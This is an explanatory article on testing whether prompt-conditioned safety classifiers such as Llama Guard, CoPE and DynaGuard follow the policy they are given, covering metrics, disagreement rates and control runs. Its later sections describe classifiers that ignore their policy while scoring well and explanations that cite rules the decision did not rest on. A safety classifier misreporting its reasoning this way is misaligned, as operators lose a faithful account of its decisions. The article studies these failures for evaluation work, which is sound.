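# Testing whether a classifier follows the policy in its prompt by using a taxonomy it was not trained on

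## Classifiers that take their policy from the prompt

A content classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of content, such as a forum post, an image or a chatbot's reply. Online platforms use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, and companies that run chatbots use them to screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies. The policy is the set of written rules that determine which content counts as a violation. A policy usually sorts violations into defined categories, such as hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, and these categories form its taxonomy.

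In the traditional design, people write the policy, annotators use it to label thousands of examples, and a model learns from those labels. The model never receives the policy text. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, the classifier has to infer the boundary between safe and unsafe content from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. The boundary and the output categories are fixed once training ends. Such a classifier is a function f(x) whose output depends only on the content x.

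A policy-conditioned classifier is a function f(x, p) of the content x and a policy p. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard formulation, in which a single prompt contains an instruction, the policy and the content, and a language model estimates the probability that the content violates the policy.

Operators want the second kind mainly because their rules change. A new rule requires new labels and another training run for f(x), but only a prompt edit for f(x, p). In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected that the moderation tools then offered by Google, OpenAI and Microsoft each enforced one fixed policy that customers could not adapt. Rules also differ between platforms. OpenAI gives the examples of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find reviews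 likely to be fake, which ordinary harm taxonomies don't cover. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) note that one platform may forbid what another permits or even promotes.

OpenAI acknowledges that, despite this flexibility, its policy-conditioned model can perform worse than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels, and that reasoning through a policy takes time and compute. In some of its launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total compute.

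### A Llama Guard prompt, part by part

Llama Guard is a classifier that Meta released in December 2023 to check conversations between people and chatbots. Its prompt has four parts, which Inan and colleagues describe and for which Meta publishes a template:

1. The guidelines are a numbered list of categories, each with a plain-text description of what is unsafe and what is safe within it. This is the slot for the policy.
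2. The type of classification is a line that directs the model to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's. The two tasks differ because users mostly ask for things and chatbots mostly supply them.
3. The conversation follows, with one or more exchanges. When the user's message is under review, the template leaves the chatbot's answer out.
4. The output format requires "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second.

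Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house and take the jewellery while the owner is away. With Meta's default guidelines in the prompt, the classifier should output "unsafe", followed by the code for Criminal Planning. The guidelines for that category forbid help with theft but let the chatbot explain how crimes happen, as long as the explanation isn't detailed enough to follow as a plan. A question about how burglars usually choose houses could therefore pass.

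Meta trained the first Llama Guard on six categories. The last column of the table shows how many user prompts annotators placed in each.

| Category | What it covers, in brief | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Violence & Hate | Encouraging violence or helping to plan it; slurs, discrimination and hateful sentiment | 1,750 |
| Sexual Content | Encouraging sex acts; sexually explicit statements | 283 |
| Guns & Illegal Weapons | Encouraging or helping with crimes that involve guns, explosives, or biological or chemical weapons | 166 |
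| Regulated or Controlled Substances | Helping people to make, pass on or consume drugs, alcohol or tobacco illegally | 566 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | Encouraging or enabling self-harm; answering someone who intends it with anything but health resources | 89 |
| Criminal Planning | Encouraging or helping with other crimes, such as arson, kidnapping or theft | 3,915 |
| None (safe) | | 7,228 |

Inan and colleagues specify that the model "should only take into account the given categories and their descriptions". If an operator deletes Criminal Planning and keeps the other five categories, the correct output for the burglary question becomes "safe", even though most people would still call the question harmful. In the notation above, f(x, p) and f(x, p′) must differ although x is the same. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a more recent classifier for text and images, also requires the decision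 to rest on the policy supplied at the time of use.

Working out the correct answer can take some care because Criminal Planning is a residual category that applies only to items that fit no other category. If the operator deletes Guns & Illegal Weapons instead, a request for help buying an illegal gun arguably moves into Criminal Planning and stays unsafe.

### How developers build one

Developers usually start with a general language model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the task. Llama Guard was fine-tuned from Llama2-7b, a model with seven billion parameters. Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from a dataset about harmlessness collected by the AI company Anthropic, and had one of Meta's models write responses, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, which normally tries to provoke harmful output, then labelled each prompt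 and each response as safe or unsafe and assigned it a category.

The resulting dataset had 13,997 annotated prompts and responses. A random 3:1 split left roughly 10,500 for fine-tuning and 3,500 for evaluation. Fine-tuning lasted about one pass over the data. Without it, Llama2-7b produced only malformed outputs on one public benchmark, instead of the required "safe" or "unsafe".

All of those labels come from one policy, the training policy. A model fine-tuned on them might follow whatever text is in the guidelines slot, or it might learn Meta's six categories and give the same answers whatever the slot contains. The second kind of model is policy-blind, meaning that it accepts p as an input but computes f(x). Chakrabarti and colleagues call the first outcome policy interpretation and the second policy memorization.

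If every training prompt carried identical guidelines, the two models would fit the examples equally well, and nothing in the training data would favour the first. Inan and colleagues tried to favour it by removing categories from some of the prompts, but this varies only which categories appear, not how they are defined. The quarter of the data used for evaluation can't distinguish the two models either, because the same red team labelled it under the same policy.

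### Precision, recall, F1 and the area under the curve

Most published results for these classifiers use four measures, which can be illustrated with ten messages. Four of the ten violate the target policy, meaning the policy in the prompt at test time. The classifier gives each message a score between 0 and 1. (Llama Guard's score comes from the probability of its first output word.) The table ranks the messages by score and, for each row, gives the precision and recall from flagging that message and every message above it.

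| Rank | Score | Correct label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | violation | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.91 | violation | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.84 | no violation | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.72 | violation | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.55 | no violation | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.41 | no violation | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.33 | violation | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.20 | no violation | 0.50 | 1.00 |
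| 9 | 0.08 | no violation | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.03 | no violation | 0.40 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the top five messages, and three of them are violations. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are violations, here 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of all violations that the classifier flags, here 3/4 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

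Different kinds of errors can produce the same F1. Raising the threshold to 0.9 leaves two flagged messages. The classifier then raises no false alarms (precision 1.00) but misses half the violations (recall 0.50), and F1 is again 0.67. Flagging all ten messages without looking at them gives an F1 of 0.57.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises precision across all levels of recall, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is commonly computed by averaging the precision at each rank where a violation appears: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.57) / 4 = 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of violations in the test set, which is 0.40 here. AUPRC values are therefore hard to compare between test sets with different shares of violations. Inan and colleagues use AUPRC for their main results, but use precision, recall and F1 for Microsoft's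 tool and GPT-4, for which they had no probabilities.

All four measures count agreement with labels that hold under one policy. If the policy changes, the third column of the table changes, and so do the results, even if every score stays the same. In one of Inan and colleagues' comparisons, on the prompts in Llama Guard's own test set, OpenAI's Moderation API had a precision of 0.874, about the same as Llama Guard's 0.880, but a recall of only 0.250 against 0.864. Some of the gap in recall comes from a difference in policies. The API had no category for drugs, and its recall on Regulated or Controlled Substances was 0.008. The messages it didn't flag in that category count as misses, although its taxonomy did not cover them.

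Inan and colleagues call a test "off-policy" when its data follow a taxonomy and guidelines different from those used in training. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In that field, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and off-policy learning means learning about one such rule from data that another rule generated. Llama Guard's "off-policy" results concern only moderation rules, so it is plainer to say that the target policy differs from the training policy. A target policy is held out when neither its text nor its rules played any part in training.

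### The models

Much of the published evidence comes from four families of models. Llama Guard has reached version 4, which has 12 billion parameters and handles text and images. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, its prompt keeps the same sections but now has fourteen default categories, whose descriptions operators can rewrite.

ShieldGemma is Google DeepMind's family of classifiers. *ShieldGemma 2* lists a first version for text, with 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters, and a second for images, with 4 billion. The second version takes an image and an instruction containing a policy definition, and returns the probability that the answer to "does this image violate the policy?" is yes.

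Zentropi, a San Francisco company, trained CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator) on policies that contradict one another. The first release, CoPE-A-9B, is adapted from Google's Gemma 2 9B and outputs a single 0 or 1. Its successor, CoPE-B-A4B, has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active in any one pass, according to Zentropi's model card, last updated in May 2026.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning about the policy before it gives a label. OpenAI released it in October 2025 as a research preview, in sizes of 120 and 20 billion parameters. The policy goes in the system message, where developers normally put standing instructions, and the content to be classified goes in the user message.

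More such models appeared in 2026. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that takes a free-form question about a safety concern and returns one continuous score. According to the paper, most existing safety classifiers still use a fixed taxonomy. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model that has a default taxonomy but also accepts a custom policy, which can add requirements or permit content.

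Developers disagree about which of the older models belong in this class. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as "prebaked" models with fixed taxonomies, and Zentropi describes them in much the same way. Both companies offer a competing model. Chakrabarti and colleagues, most of whose co-authors work outside Zentropi, list ShieldGemma under pre-defined policies but Llama Guard 4 as adaptable through its prompt. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), however, lists "Policy-Aware Classification" as an advantage of that model. Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 both have a place in the prompt for policy text, so the disagreement is about how much that text changes the output, which has to be measured.

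## How a classifier can score well without reading the policy

Putting a benchmark's policy in the prompt and counting the correct labels gives only weak evidence that a classifier follows that policy, because sensible moderation policies agree about most content. Nearly every policy on hate speech forbids a call to burn down a mosque and permits a complaint about train fares, so a classifier labels both posts correctly whichever policy it applies. Only items on which two policies differ can show which one it applied.

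Here, a classifier "reads" its policy if its label changes when a rule change alters the correct label, and stays the same otherwise. This definition does not cover whether the classifier understands the rules in any richer sense.

### The disagreement rate

The disagreement rate, d, is the share of test items that the training policy and the target policy label differently. A policy-blind classifier that reproduces the training policy's labels without error is correct on every item where the two policies agree. Because there are only two labels, it is wrong on every item where they disagree. Its accuracy is therefore 1 − d on the whole benchmark and 0 on the disagreeing items.

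Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 items and the policies disagree on 50 of them. A second classifier reads the target policy and applies it with 93% accuracy on every kind of item.

| Classifier | All 1,000 items | 950 items where the policies agree | 50 items where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-blind, perfect under the training policy | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Policy-reading, right 93% of the time | 93% | 93% | 93% |

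The blind classifier would rank first on a leaderboard. It scores higher than the reader whenever d, the share of disagreeing items, is smaller than the reader's error rate. If that error rate is 7%, the test set needs more than 70 disagreeing items in 1,000 for the reader to score higher.

Real classifiers make mistakes under their training policy too. If a blind classifier is right with probability q under that policy, its accuracy under the target policy is q(1 − d) + (1 − q)d. The second term counts items where it misapplies the training policy and happens to give the target policy's label. With d = 0.05 and q = 0.98, the result is 93.2%, about the same as the reader's accuracy. With q = 0.95, it is 90.5%, which is 2.5 points below the reader, but a better base model or cleaner training labels could equally produce a gap of that size.

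Switching from accuracy to F1 doesn't solve the problem, because the blind classifier can still score higher than the reader. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 items violate the target policy, and the 50 disagreements are all violations that the training policy permits. The blind classifier misses those 50 and makes no other errors, so it has a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.91. If the reader errs on 7% of each class, it finds 279 violations and raises 49 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.89.

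The value of d depends on the items as well as the policies. Two policies that differ only about alcohol may produce different labels for a third of the posts in a cocktail forum and for almost none elsewhere. On the quarter of its data that Meta set aside to test Llama Guard, d is zero. A new taxonomy doesn't guarantee a large d either. OpenAI's moderation taxonomy has separate categories for hate, for hate that calls for violence and for violence. Inan and colleagues note that Llama Guard doesn't distinguish them, but a post in any of the three is likely to be unsafe under both taxonomies. Measuring d requires labels for the same items under both policies, and a benchmark normally has labels under only one.

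### Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation set

Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on 1,680 items that OpenAI had released in 2022, labelled under OpenAI's own taxonomy. They used three versions of the prompt. The first kept the categories of Llama Guard's training policy, the second gave OpenAI's categories with short descriptions, and the third added two to four examples for each of OpenAI's categories. For comparison, they ran two classifiers that take no policy, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for attributes such as toxicity, insults and threats.

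| Classifier and prompt | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.787 |
| Llama Guard, its own training categories | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard, OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.856 |
| Llama Guard, OpenAI's categories and examples | 0.872 |

In the second row, Llama Guard had the wrong taxonomy in its prompt and still came within 0.019 of the classifier that OpenAI had trained on data of the same kind. Perspective scored 0.787 even though it has no category for self-harm and can't accept a policy. This benchmark mostly measures a general sense of what counts as harmful, which a classifier can have without being given a policy.

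Replacing Llama Guard's categories with OpenAI's improved its performance by 0.010. Inan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model adapts to a taxonomy through its prompt. The gain does show that the text in the guidelines slot affected at least some of the scores, so Llama Guard isn't entirely policy-blind.

The 0.010 gain in AUPRC doesn't show how much of the policy the model followed. It might be most of the gain possible from following the policy perfectly if the two taxonomies disagree on only a handful of the 1,680 items, or a small part of it if they disagree on hundreds. We can't tell which without knowing d for this set, and AUPRC doesn't convert into a count of items.

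The gain could also be due to chance. For scale, an accuracy near 85% on 1,680 items has a standard error of about 0.9 points. This figure doesn't test the gain, because AUPRC isn't an accuracy and two runs on the same items share much of their sampling error. But it suggests that a difference of 0.010 needs an error bar, and the published comparison has none. Rewording a prompt can also shift a model's scores for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the words. A run with a third, irrelevant list of categories would have helped to separate that effect from adaptation.

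The examples raised Llama Guard's score by another 0.025, enough to put it ahead of OpenAI's classifier. Some of the examples were safe items that resemble violations, which could teach the model how OpenAI distinguishes the two. But examples also show what the texts in a dataset look like and what form the answer should take. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, separated these effects. They gave language models 16 worked examples per prompt, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 12 set-ups (six models of up to 175 billion parameters, each with two ways of extracting an answer), the random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification tasks. Replacing the example texts with unrelated text lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tried.

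Those models are old, and none was a safety classifier. Still, the result means the 0.025 gain isn't evidence that the model reads the policy until someone repeats the run with the examples' labels scrambled. If most of the gain remains, the examples were mainly familiarising the model with OpenAI's data.

### CoPE on two hate-speech sets

If the argument about d is right, a classifier trained to read policies should outperform other models on a test full of unusual policies, but not on a test where the labels follow the ordinary notion of harm. Two results from Chakrabarti and colleagues fit this prediction. They compared CoPE with other models on their own hate-speech set, whose posts and policy variants they had kept out of training, and on Ethos, a public hate-speech benchmark. The table gives precision, recall and F1 in percent.

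| Model | Developers' own set | Ethos |
|---|---|---|
| CoPE-A-9B | 89 / 93 / 91 | 80 / 88 / 84 |
| GPT-4o | 97 / 78 / 87 | 91 / 78 / 84 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 68 / 98 / 80 | 82 / 82 / 82 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 88 / 64 / 74 | 87 / 79 / 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 / 96 / 73 | 62 / 92 / 74 |

CoPE leads LlamaGuard3 by 17 points of F1 on the first set and by 1 point on Ethos. F1 depends on the share of violations in a set, so the scores can't strictly be compared between the two sets, but the size of CoPE's lead within each set can.

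The Ethos score of 84 isn't evidence that the classifier read the policy, though Chakrabarti and colleagues interpret it as "strong generalization to unseen policy specifications". LlamaGuard3 and ShieldGemma, which they class as fixed-taxonomy models, score 83 and 82 on the same benchmark. A likely reason is that the labels follow a common-sense idea of hate speech, which every model in the table has learned from its training. The researchers complain that most public benchmarks don't disclose the guidelines that annotators worked from, or specify no more than "label hate speech".

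The first set may favour CoPE, which would also explain the 17-point lead. CoPE's developers wrote the set's policies in the same standard format as the training policies, and the held-back variants come from the same families. The labels also came from the same process, which used SafetyKit, a commercial moderation tool built on GPT-4, with human review concentrated on cases where two wordings of a policy produced different labels. CoPE could have learned the format and the labelling habits as well as how to read a policy, and that familiarity would help on the first set but not on Ethos.

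GPT-4o is a partial check, because nobody had fine-tuned it on CoPE's policies. It shows the same pattern, beating LlamaGuard3 by 13 points on the developers' set and by 1 point on Ethos. Familiarity with the policy format can't explain this difference, though shared labelling habits might, since a related model produced most of the labels. LlamaGuard3's errors also suggest that the gap comes from differences in policy. Its precision is almost identical on the two sets, but its recall is 15 points lower on the developers' set, as expected if the developers' policies forbid kinds of speech that its own taxonomy permits.

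For the fixed-taxonomy models, Chakrabarti and colleagues mapped each policy to the model's own categories. LlamaGuard3's score of 74 may therefore reflect its built-in definition of hate, in which case it doesn't show how the model responds to a custom policy in its prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, a general model that accepts any policy as text, scored 73 on the same set, so accepting a custom policy does not guarantee a higher score.

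On balance, the two tables make it likely that part of CoPE's lead comes from following the policies, but how large a part is unknown. Using policies and labels from an outside group would remove the advantage CoPE gets from being tested on its developers' own. A separate score for the items on which the policies disagree, for instance through flip pairs, would exclude the items on which they agree, which a classifier can get right without reading the policy.

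### Control runs

A control run takes less work and needs no new benchmark. The tester repeats the test with the policy removed, replaced or reworded and checks whether the output changes as it should. The example with 1,000 items gives the expected accuracies.

| Policy in the prompt | Labels that count as correct | Policy-blind | Policy-reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target policy | Target policy's | 95% | 93% |
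| Training policy (a wrong policy) | Target policy's | 95% | 88.7% |
| Target policy with every verdict reversed | Reversed | 5% | 93% |

**Wrong policy.** A classifier that reads the policy should score worse when the prompt contains the wrong rules, because it applies those rules with the same 93% reliability. The drop in the example is only 4.3 points, since the two policies agree on 95% of the items. A small drop is therefore ambiguous in the same way as Llama Guard's small gain. Choosing a wrong policy that often disagrees with the target policy, or looking only at the items where the two differ, avoids this problem.

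Deleting the policy from the prompt measures how well the classifier can score from the content alone. If the score barely changes, the policy text contributed little to the original result, either because the model ignores it or because the policy matches what the model would have said anyway. A large drop is harder to interpret, because the model may have needed the rules or may have done badly because the prompt was unlike any it saw in training. The way the tester deletes the policy also matters, because if the prompt contains an empty list of rules, the correct answer is that nothing violates them, while a prompt that never mentions rules has no correct answer.

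An inverted policy, which reverses every verdict, raises the disagreement rate from 5% to 95%, so the two classifiers score at opposite ends of the scale. But a model can pass without using any of the rules. It can keep its own fixed notion of harm, notice the one instruction that swaps the answers, and output the opposite word each time. Failing isn't conclusive either, because a model may not follow an instruction to call a death threat acceptable and still follow a realistic policy that permits swearing.

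Rewording or reordering the policy doesn't change the correct labels, so the classifier's output shouldn't change either. A classifier that ignores the policy passes this test perfectly, so the test is useful only alongside one in which the correct labels change.

### Where control runs come from

Researchers worked out most of this before policy-conditioned classifiers existed, while studying whether language models follow instructions in general. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, using more than 30 prompt templates. Some templates described the task correctly, some asked for something different, and some inserted an irrelevant remark, such as a warning about boiling bonito flakes for too long. The last group contained only the two sentences.

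Their most striking case is T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on many tasks phrased as instructions. Given a proper question, it answered correctly 78% of the time. When the prompt asked whether the text was grammatically correct, it also scored 78% against the same labels. Every sentence in the dataset was grammatical, so a model that followed this prompt would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. The two tasks therefore had a disagreement rate of 47.3%, which is large enough to show clearly that T0++ was still doing the original task.

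Webson and Pavlick considered two explanations for results like this. A model might lack competence and answer equally poorly whatever the prompt, or it might lack compliance and ignore the prompt. They thought neither was sufficient. The models did too well to be generally incompetent, and they did respond to the prompts, since they performed far worse on templates with no added text than on templates with an irrelevant remark. Even irrelevant text restored much of the lost performance, so a lower score in the no-policy run doesn't prove that the classifier had used the policy's meaning. Webson and Pavlick warned of an "illusion of instruction following", in which users come to believe that a model is obeying them because the interface accepts their instructions.

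A later Google-led experiment, described in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), gave models worked examples with all the labels reversed. One of the tasks was hate-speech detection on Ethos. The researchers scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that follows the reversed examples should score well below 50%, and a model that relies on its own notion of the task should score about the same as before. Scores near 50% indicate that the examples weakened the model's prior idea of the task without replacing it. The average score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models' scores hardly changed.

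Fine-tuning on instructions made models less likely to follow reversed labels. Measured against the original labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell to as low as 31%, whereas the versions fine-tuned on instructions never dropped below chance. Safety classifiers are usually fine-tuned too, on much narrower tasks, so there is some reason to expect the same of them. Reversed labels also give more cause for concern than the random labels that Min and colleagues used. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that performance, averaged over 100 runs, is usually significantly worse with reversed labels. Unlike random labels, reversed labels give a model a consistent alternative rule to follow.

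Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, moved the inversion from the examples into the instruction. They told models, for example, to output "negative" whenever a film review was positive. Across nine datasets of 100 items each, GPT-4 and ChatGPT did about as well as random guessing when the instruction swapped the names of the two labels. GPT-4's results varied widely by dataset, however. On a set of film reviews, it lost 5 points and so followed the swap almost perfectly. On SICK, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it lost 99 points and so ignored the swap almost entirely. Results by category are therefore needed to tell whether an average near 50% on an inverted run comes from a model that follows the instruction on half the material and ignores it on the rest.

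Asking the models to reason step by step raised both above chance, but GPT-4 still scored 24.3 points lower than it did with ordinary labels. Both models date from early 2023, so their scores don't show how current systems perform. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the same nine datasets and the same kinds of relabelling to test models that also accept images.

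### Control runs on recent classifiers

Control runs on policy-conditioned classifiers are still scarce. The clearest set is in *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026), which tested DynaGuard-8B, a classifier trained to accept a list of written rules, and Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, with and without its reasoning mode.

Removing all the rules lowered the models' accuracy by 12 to 20 points. F1 fell from 26.9% for Qwen3-4B, 55.1% for its reasoning mode and 56.6% for DynaGuard to below 6% for all of them, because the models now called nearly everything safe. That is the right answer when there are no rules to break, so this result alone would suggest that all of them read their policies.

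In the next, more demanding run, Li, Zhao and Xiao deleted only the rule or rules that each unsafe item violated, which changes the correct label to safe. Qwen3-4B changed its label to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% with reasoning switched on. DynaGuard, the specialised classifier, did so in 36%. It seems to have detected that a list of rules was present and then labelled many items by a general notion of harm, regardless of what the list contained.

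This is a better design than full inversion because an operator could plausibly want the resulting policy, and a model can't pass by swapping its output words. Inan and colleagues made the same change when they removed violated categories from some of Llama Guard's training prompts and relabelled those examples as safe. The test works only if the remaining rules don't also cover the item, as Criminal Planning can cover a request about illegal guns. The flip rate also has to be read alongside the model's results under the full policy, since a model that rarely flags anything has few labels to change. Qwen3-4B's F1 of 26.9% suggests that it missed many violations under the full policy, so its 64% may be less impressive than it sounds. Missed violations don't explain DynaGuard's poor result, since its F1 was the highest of the three.

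They then shuffled the order of the rules on a benchmark called GuardSet-X, a change that should make no difference.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered (mean) | Items with a consistent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

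DynaGuard had the best accuracy in the original order and lost 7.4 points when the order changed. This drop and its flip rate make it a real counterpart to the invented classifier at the start of the section, because it ranked first on the ordinary test but did worst when it had to notice a missing rule. Li, Zhao and Xiao also say that fine-tuning had eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. That is plausible, but they compared it with a model half its size, and a better test would compare it with the model it was fine-tuned from. They were also making the case for their own classifier.

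*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar divergence for image classifiers. Compared with standard fine-tuning, training with randomised policies raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 by 7.2 points but lowered its score on the paper's measure of adaptation to shifted policies by 9.7 points.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a useful variant for AI agents. A model that predicts the consequences of an agent's actions receives the full policy for the task, constraints extracted from a subset of training cases, or, on one benchmark, general safety guidance with no task-specific rules. General guidance is a better control than an empty policy slot because the prompt keeps its usual format, so a difference between the results with the full policy and with general guidance is more likely to come from the specific rules.

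### Why an explanation is weak evidence

Control runs are still needed when a classifier writes out its reasoning, even if the reasoning cites the policy. An explanation might state that a post violates rule 4 because it offers a controlled substance for sale. Since rule 4 does forbid that, the classifier would appear to have read the rule even if it had not.

A policy-blind classifier could produce the same sentence by deciding from the content alone that the post is harmful, then searching the prompt for the rule that fits best. The text doesn't show whether the rule played any part in the decision. Developers sometimes produce explanations in this order when they prepare training data. Li, Zhao and Xiao gave a larger model the correct verdict and the numbers of the violated rules, then had it write the rationales for their training examples. They did this for a good reason, to keep the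 reasoning and the label consistent, and the method shows how easily a model can write a fluent rationale that cites rules after the answer is fixed.

The explanation may also misreport the rules. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they were asked to interpret. OpenAI chose not to optimize the reasoning directly during training because it thought doing so could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring the model. An operator may therefore see a correct label justified by a rule that isn't in the policy, or an accurate summary of the policy followed by a label that contradicts it. *ConsisGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with separate training steps to tie its deliberation to its verdict, which would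 be unnecessary if the deliberation reliably determined the verdict.

Reasoning can still improve the labels. Qwen3-4B dropped its unsafe verdict more often with reasoning switched on, and its labels changed less when the rules were reordered. This evidence came from altering the rules and observing the labels, so it doesn't depend on the model describing its own reasoning accurately. *PolicyShiftGuard* found that training the final decision directly improved adaptation more than training on free-form rationales.

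A classifier's explanation is most useful for predicting how its label should change when the policy changes. If the explanation for an "unsafe" label is that the post violates rule 4, the tester can delete rule 4, check that no other rule covers the post, and run the classifier again. If the label is still "unsafe", the decision didn't depend on rule 4.

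## Choosing a taxonomy that differs from the training taxonomy

Control runs alter the policy in an existing test. A tester can also write or borrow a policy whose taxonomy differs from the training taxonomy, and label content under that policy from the start. How much the tester can learn this way depends on how the two taxonomies differ.

### Six kinds of difference

The examples in the table use Llama Guard's six categories as the training taxonomy. A shortcut is any way of producing the correct label without applying the rules in the prompt.

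| Change | Example | Shortcut that stops working | Shortcut that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed categories | Criminal Planning becomes "Category K" with the same definition | Recognising a familiar name | Applying the trained definitions |
| Split or merged categories | Violence & Hate becomes two categories | Returning the trained category codes | A fixed notion of harm, if only "safe" and "unsafe" count |
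| Moved boundary | The drugs category covers selling but no longer using | One fixed boundary | A scale of harm with a cut-off that depends on how strict the policy sounds |
| New subject area | A category for animal cruelty | Recalling the trained categories | A general sense of harm |
| Permission for what is usually banned | A crime-fiction site allows graphic killings | A general sense of harm | Calling everything safe once the policy contains a permission |
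| Ban on what is usually harmless | A bank's chatbot may not discuss rival banks | A general sense of harm | Flagging every message that contains a word from the rule |

Renaming a category doesn't change any safe or unsafe labels, so the disagreement rate stays at zero. Renaming can expose a classifier that depends on familiar names, but a classifier that ignores the policy in its prompt will still pass. Splitting or merging categories doesn't change those labels either, so the test also has to score the category codes.

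A classifier can handle many boundary changes while using very little of the policy's text, even though those changes alter the correct labels. Suppose it gives each item a single harm score h(x), estimates a cut-off t(p) from the tone of the policy p, and flags the item when h(x) > t(p). If each stricter policy forbids everything the looser one forbids and more, this classifier can label every item correctly.

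A classifier that gives each post a single harm score h, and uses the policy only to set the threshold t above which it flags posts, can't follow both of two policies that rank posts differently. Suppose policy p forbids insults about religion and permits insults about nationality, and policy q does the reverse. If post a insults a religion and post b insults a nationality, correct labels require h(a) > t(p) ≥ h(b) under p and h(b) > t(q) ≥ h(a) under q. No single scale of harm satisfies both, because post a would have to score higher than post b under p and lower under q.

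Permissions and unusual bans make the policy conflict with a general sense of harm, but they work as tests only if the items are well chosen. A test of the crime-fiction permission needs some posts that still violate another rule, so that a classifier can't succeed by calling everything safe. A test of the ban on rival banks needs some compliant messages that contain the word "bank".

### Llama Guard's six categories and OpenAI's eleven

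A taxonomy borrowed from another provider usually mixes several of these changes. OpenAI's Moderation API had eleven categories when Inan and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard in 2023. OpenAI has since added categories for advice on wrongdoing, so a mapping to the current API would differ. Matching the eleven categories to Llama Guard's by their definitions gives the following mapping.

| OpenAI category | Closest Llama Guard category | Where labels are likely to differ |
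|---|---|---|
| Hate | Violence & Hate | Few differences |
| Hate with threats | Violence & Hate | Few differences |
| Harassment | No full counterpart | Insults without a slur or a protected group |
| Harassment with threats | Violence & Hate | Few differences |
| Violence | Violence & Hate | Descriptions that don't encourage violence |
| Graphic violence | No full counterpart | Detailed descriptions of injuries |
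| Self-harm | Suicide & Self-Harm | Depictions that don't encourage it |
| Intent to self-harm | Suicide & Self-Harm, in part | A user's own disclosure, since Llama Guard's rule concerns the reply |
| Self-harm instructions | Suicide & Self-Harm | Few differences |
| Sexual content | Sexual Content | Few differences |
| Sexual content involving minors | Sexual Content | Few differences |
| No counterpart | Guns & Illegal Weapons | Requests to obtain or make weapons |
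| No counterpart | Regulated or Controlled Substances | Nearly every violation |
| No counterpart | Criminal Planning | Theft, fraud and other non-violent crime |

The published counts for Llama Guard's dataset give a first estimate of the disagreement rate without new labels. Of its 13,997 items, 4,647 belong to the three categories with no counterpart in OpenAI's taxonomy. If that taxonomy permits all 4,647 items, the two policies disagree on at least 33% of the dataset.

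The same counts help explain the Moderation API's low recall on Llama Guard's test set. Only 2,122 of the 6,769 unsafe items, or 31%, belong to the three categories that have counterparts in OpenAI's taxonomy. A classifier that applied OpenAI's rules perfectly would therefore have a recall of about 0.31 under Llama Guard's labels. The API's recall was 0.250, so most of the violations it missed were probably outside its taxonomy.

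A better estimate requires people to label one sample under both policies. They should assign the second label without seeing the first. With a simple random sample, the estimate is the share of items whose two labels differ. If 24 of 300 items differ, the estimate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 12%.

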